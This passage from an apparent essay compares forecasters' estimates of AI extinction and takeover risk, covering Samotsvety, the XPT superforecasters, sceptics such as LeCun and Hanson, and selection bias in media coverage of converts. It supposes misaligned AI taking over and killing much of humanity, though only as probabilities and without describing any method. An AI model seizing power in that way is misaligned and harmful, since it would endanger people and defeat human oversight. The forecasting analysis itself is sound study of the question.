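Other forecasters did not change their conclusions. Robin Hanson, an economist who reasons from the long-run history of growth, argued in March 2023 that a sudden AI takeover would require a long list of unlikely assumptions. Yann LeCun expected human-level AI fairly soon but still put the risk near zero. In October 2024, he said that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and he dismissed talk of an existential threat as nonsense.

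Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, decline to put a number on extinction risk from AI, so they cannot be included in a measure of whether the gap narrowed. They argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no suitable class of past events and no tested theory to calculate from. In 2025 they described AI as a "normal technology" that would take decades to change the economy.

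Astral Codex Ten lists the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's estimate as 2%. That number probably comes from a post earlier that month in which Aaronson wrote that he might accept a 2% risk of catastrophe in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. His estimate of the actual risk could be higher or lower than the risk he might accept. Around then, he and Hanson recorded a conversation about futures other than "the Yudkowskyan doom scenario". Aaronson announced it in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, adding that his own views were more complicated than "anti-doomerist".

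Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, interviewed a later convert, an economist who had kept his estimate low because he thought only about an alien superintelligence wiping people out, and the arguments for that seemed plainly wrong to him. After thinking about AI agents and reading other people's forecasts, he decided he had been considering the wrong scenarios and raised his estimate. Actual systems helped to change his mind, as the disposition hypothesis predicts, but they did so by suggesting other routes to disaster, not by improving his opinion of the classical argument.

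### Samotsvety

In 2022, thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. That was about as high as a typical AI safety researcher's estimate. The XPT's superforecasters, who also had excellent records, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the same date at 2.13%.

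The questions differ because a takeover might not kill anyone. In 2023 Christiano thought that most people would die in roughly half of takeovers. If Samotsvety's members agreed, their 25% would imply about a 12% chance of a takeover that deadly. The XPT's threshold for an AI catastrophe is lower, at a tenth of humanity dead. The gap between the two groups of forecasters would still be about sixfold, about the same as the gap between superforecasters and AI experts within the XPT.

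Samotsvety's members may have spent longer on the question or known more about AI than the typical superforecaster. They may also have taken an interest in AI forecasting because they were already worried. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten reported that Lifland, a member of the group, put the risk at 35%. Eight months earlier, his median date for AGI had been about 2050, so his high estimate did not depend on expecting AGI soon.

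Forecasters with strong records on short-run questions evidently don't always give low estimates of AI risk. Samotsvety's members were good at the kind of forecasting where base rates work well, yet their estimate was close to those of people who reason from arguments. This suggests that the two ways of thinking are partly skills that the same person can use on different questions. Current estimates from the same 13 people would be valuable, but no repeat of their takeover forecast is known.

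Harford describes a project that uses AI forecasters, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The medians of the XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts both fall within these limits, so the forecasts don't support one group's estimate over the other's.

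### Why prominent converts are a biased sample

News coverage after 2022 could easily lead readers to overestimate how many sceptics had become worried, because a famous scientist who becomes afraid of their own field makes the news more often than one who remains unafraid. In September 2026, for example, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that leading figures in AI had backed the warning.

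Selective media coverage can greatly distort readers' impression of how sceptics' views have changed. Imagine 1,000 well-known sceptics, of whom 50 become much more worried over four years, 50 become much less worried and 900 don't change. If the media cover 60% of the first group, 5% of the second and 1% of the third, readers will hear about roughly 42 people, 30 of whom became more worried, even though sceptics as a whole have not moved.

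Forecasters who moved also influence each other. The AI Futures Project named METR's report as its biggest single reason for moving in November 2026, and Christiano cited METR as well. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines, and he writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's interview added to this. Mowshowitz also lists Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, among those who now expect superintelligence by 2030. Treating these as four independent judgements would count METR's report several times.

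The forecasters who held steady are no more representative than those who moved. Yudkowsky has written a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and LeCun has publicly ridiculed the idea for years. Both would lose a lot by changing their minds, and both are famous partly because their views are so far apart. Someone whose estimate rose from 3% to 6% has no reason to announce it.

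A fairer sample would start from a list made before ChatGPT, such as everyone who had published an estimate by October 2022. Researchers would then have to ask all of them for a new estimate, including those who had lost interest and stopped writing about the subject.
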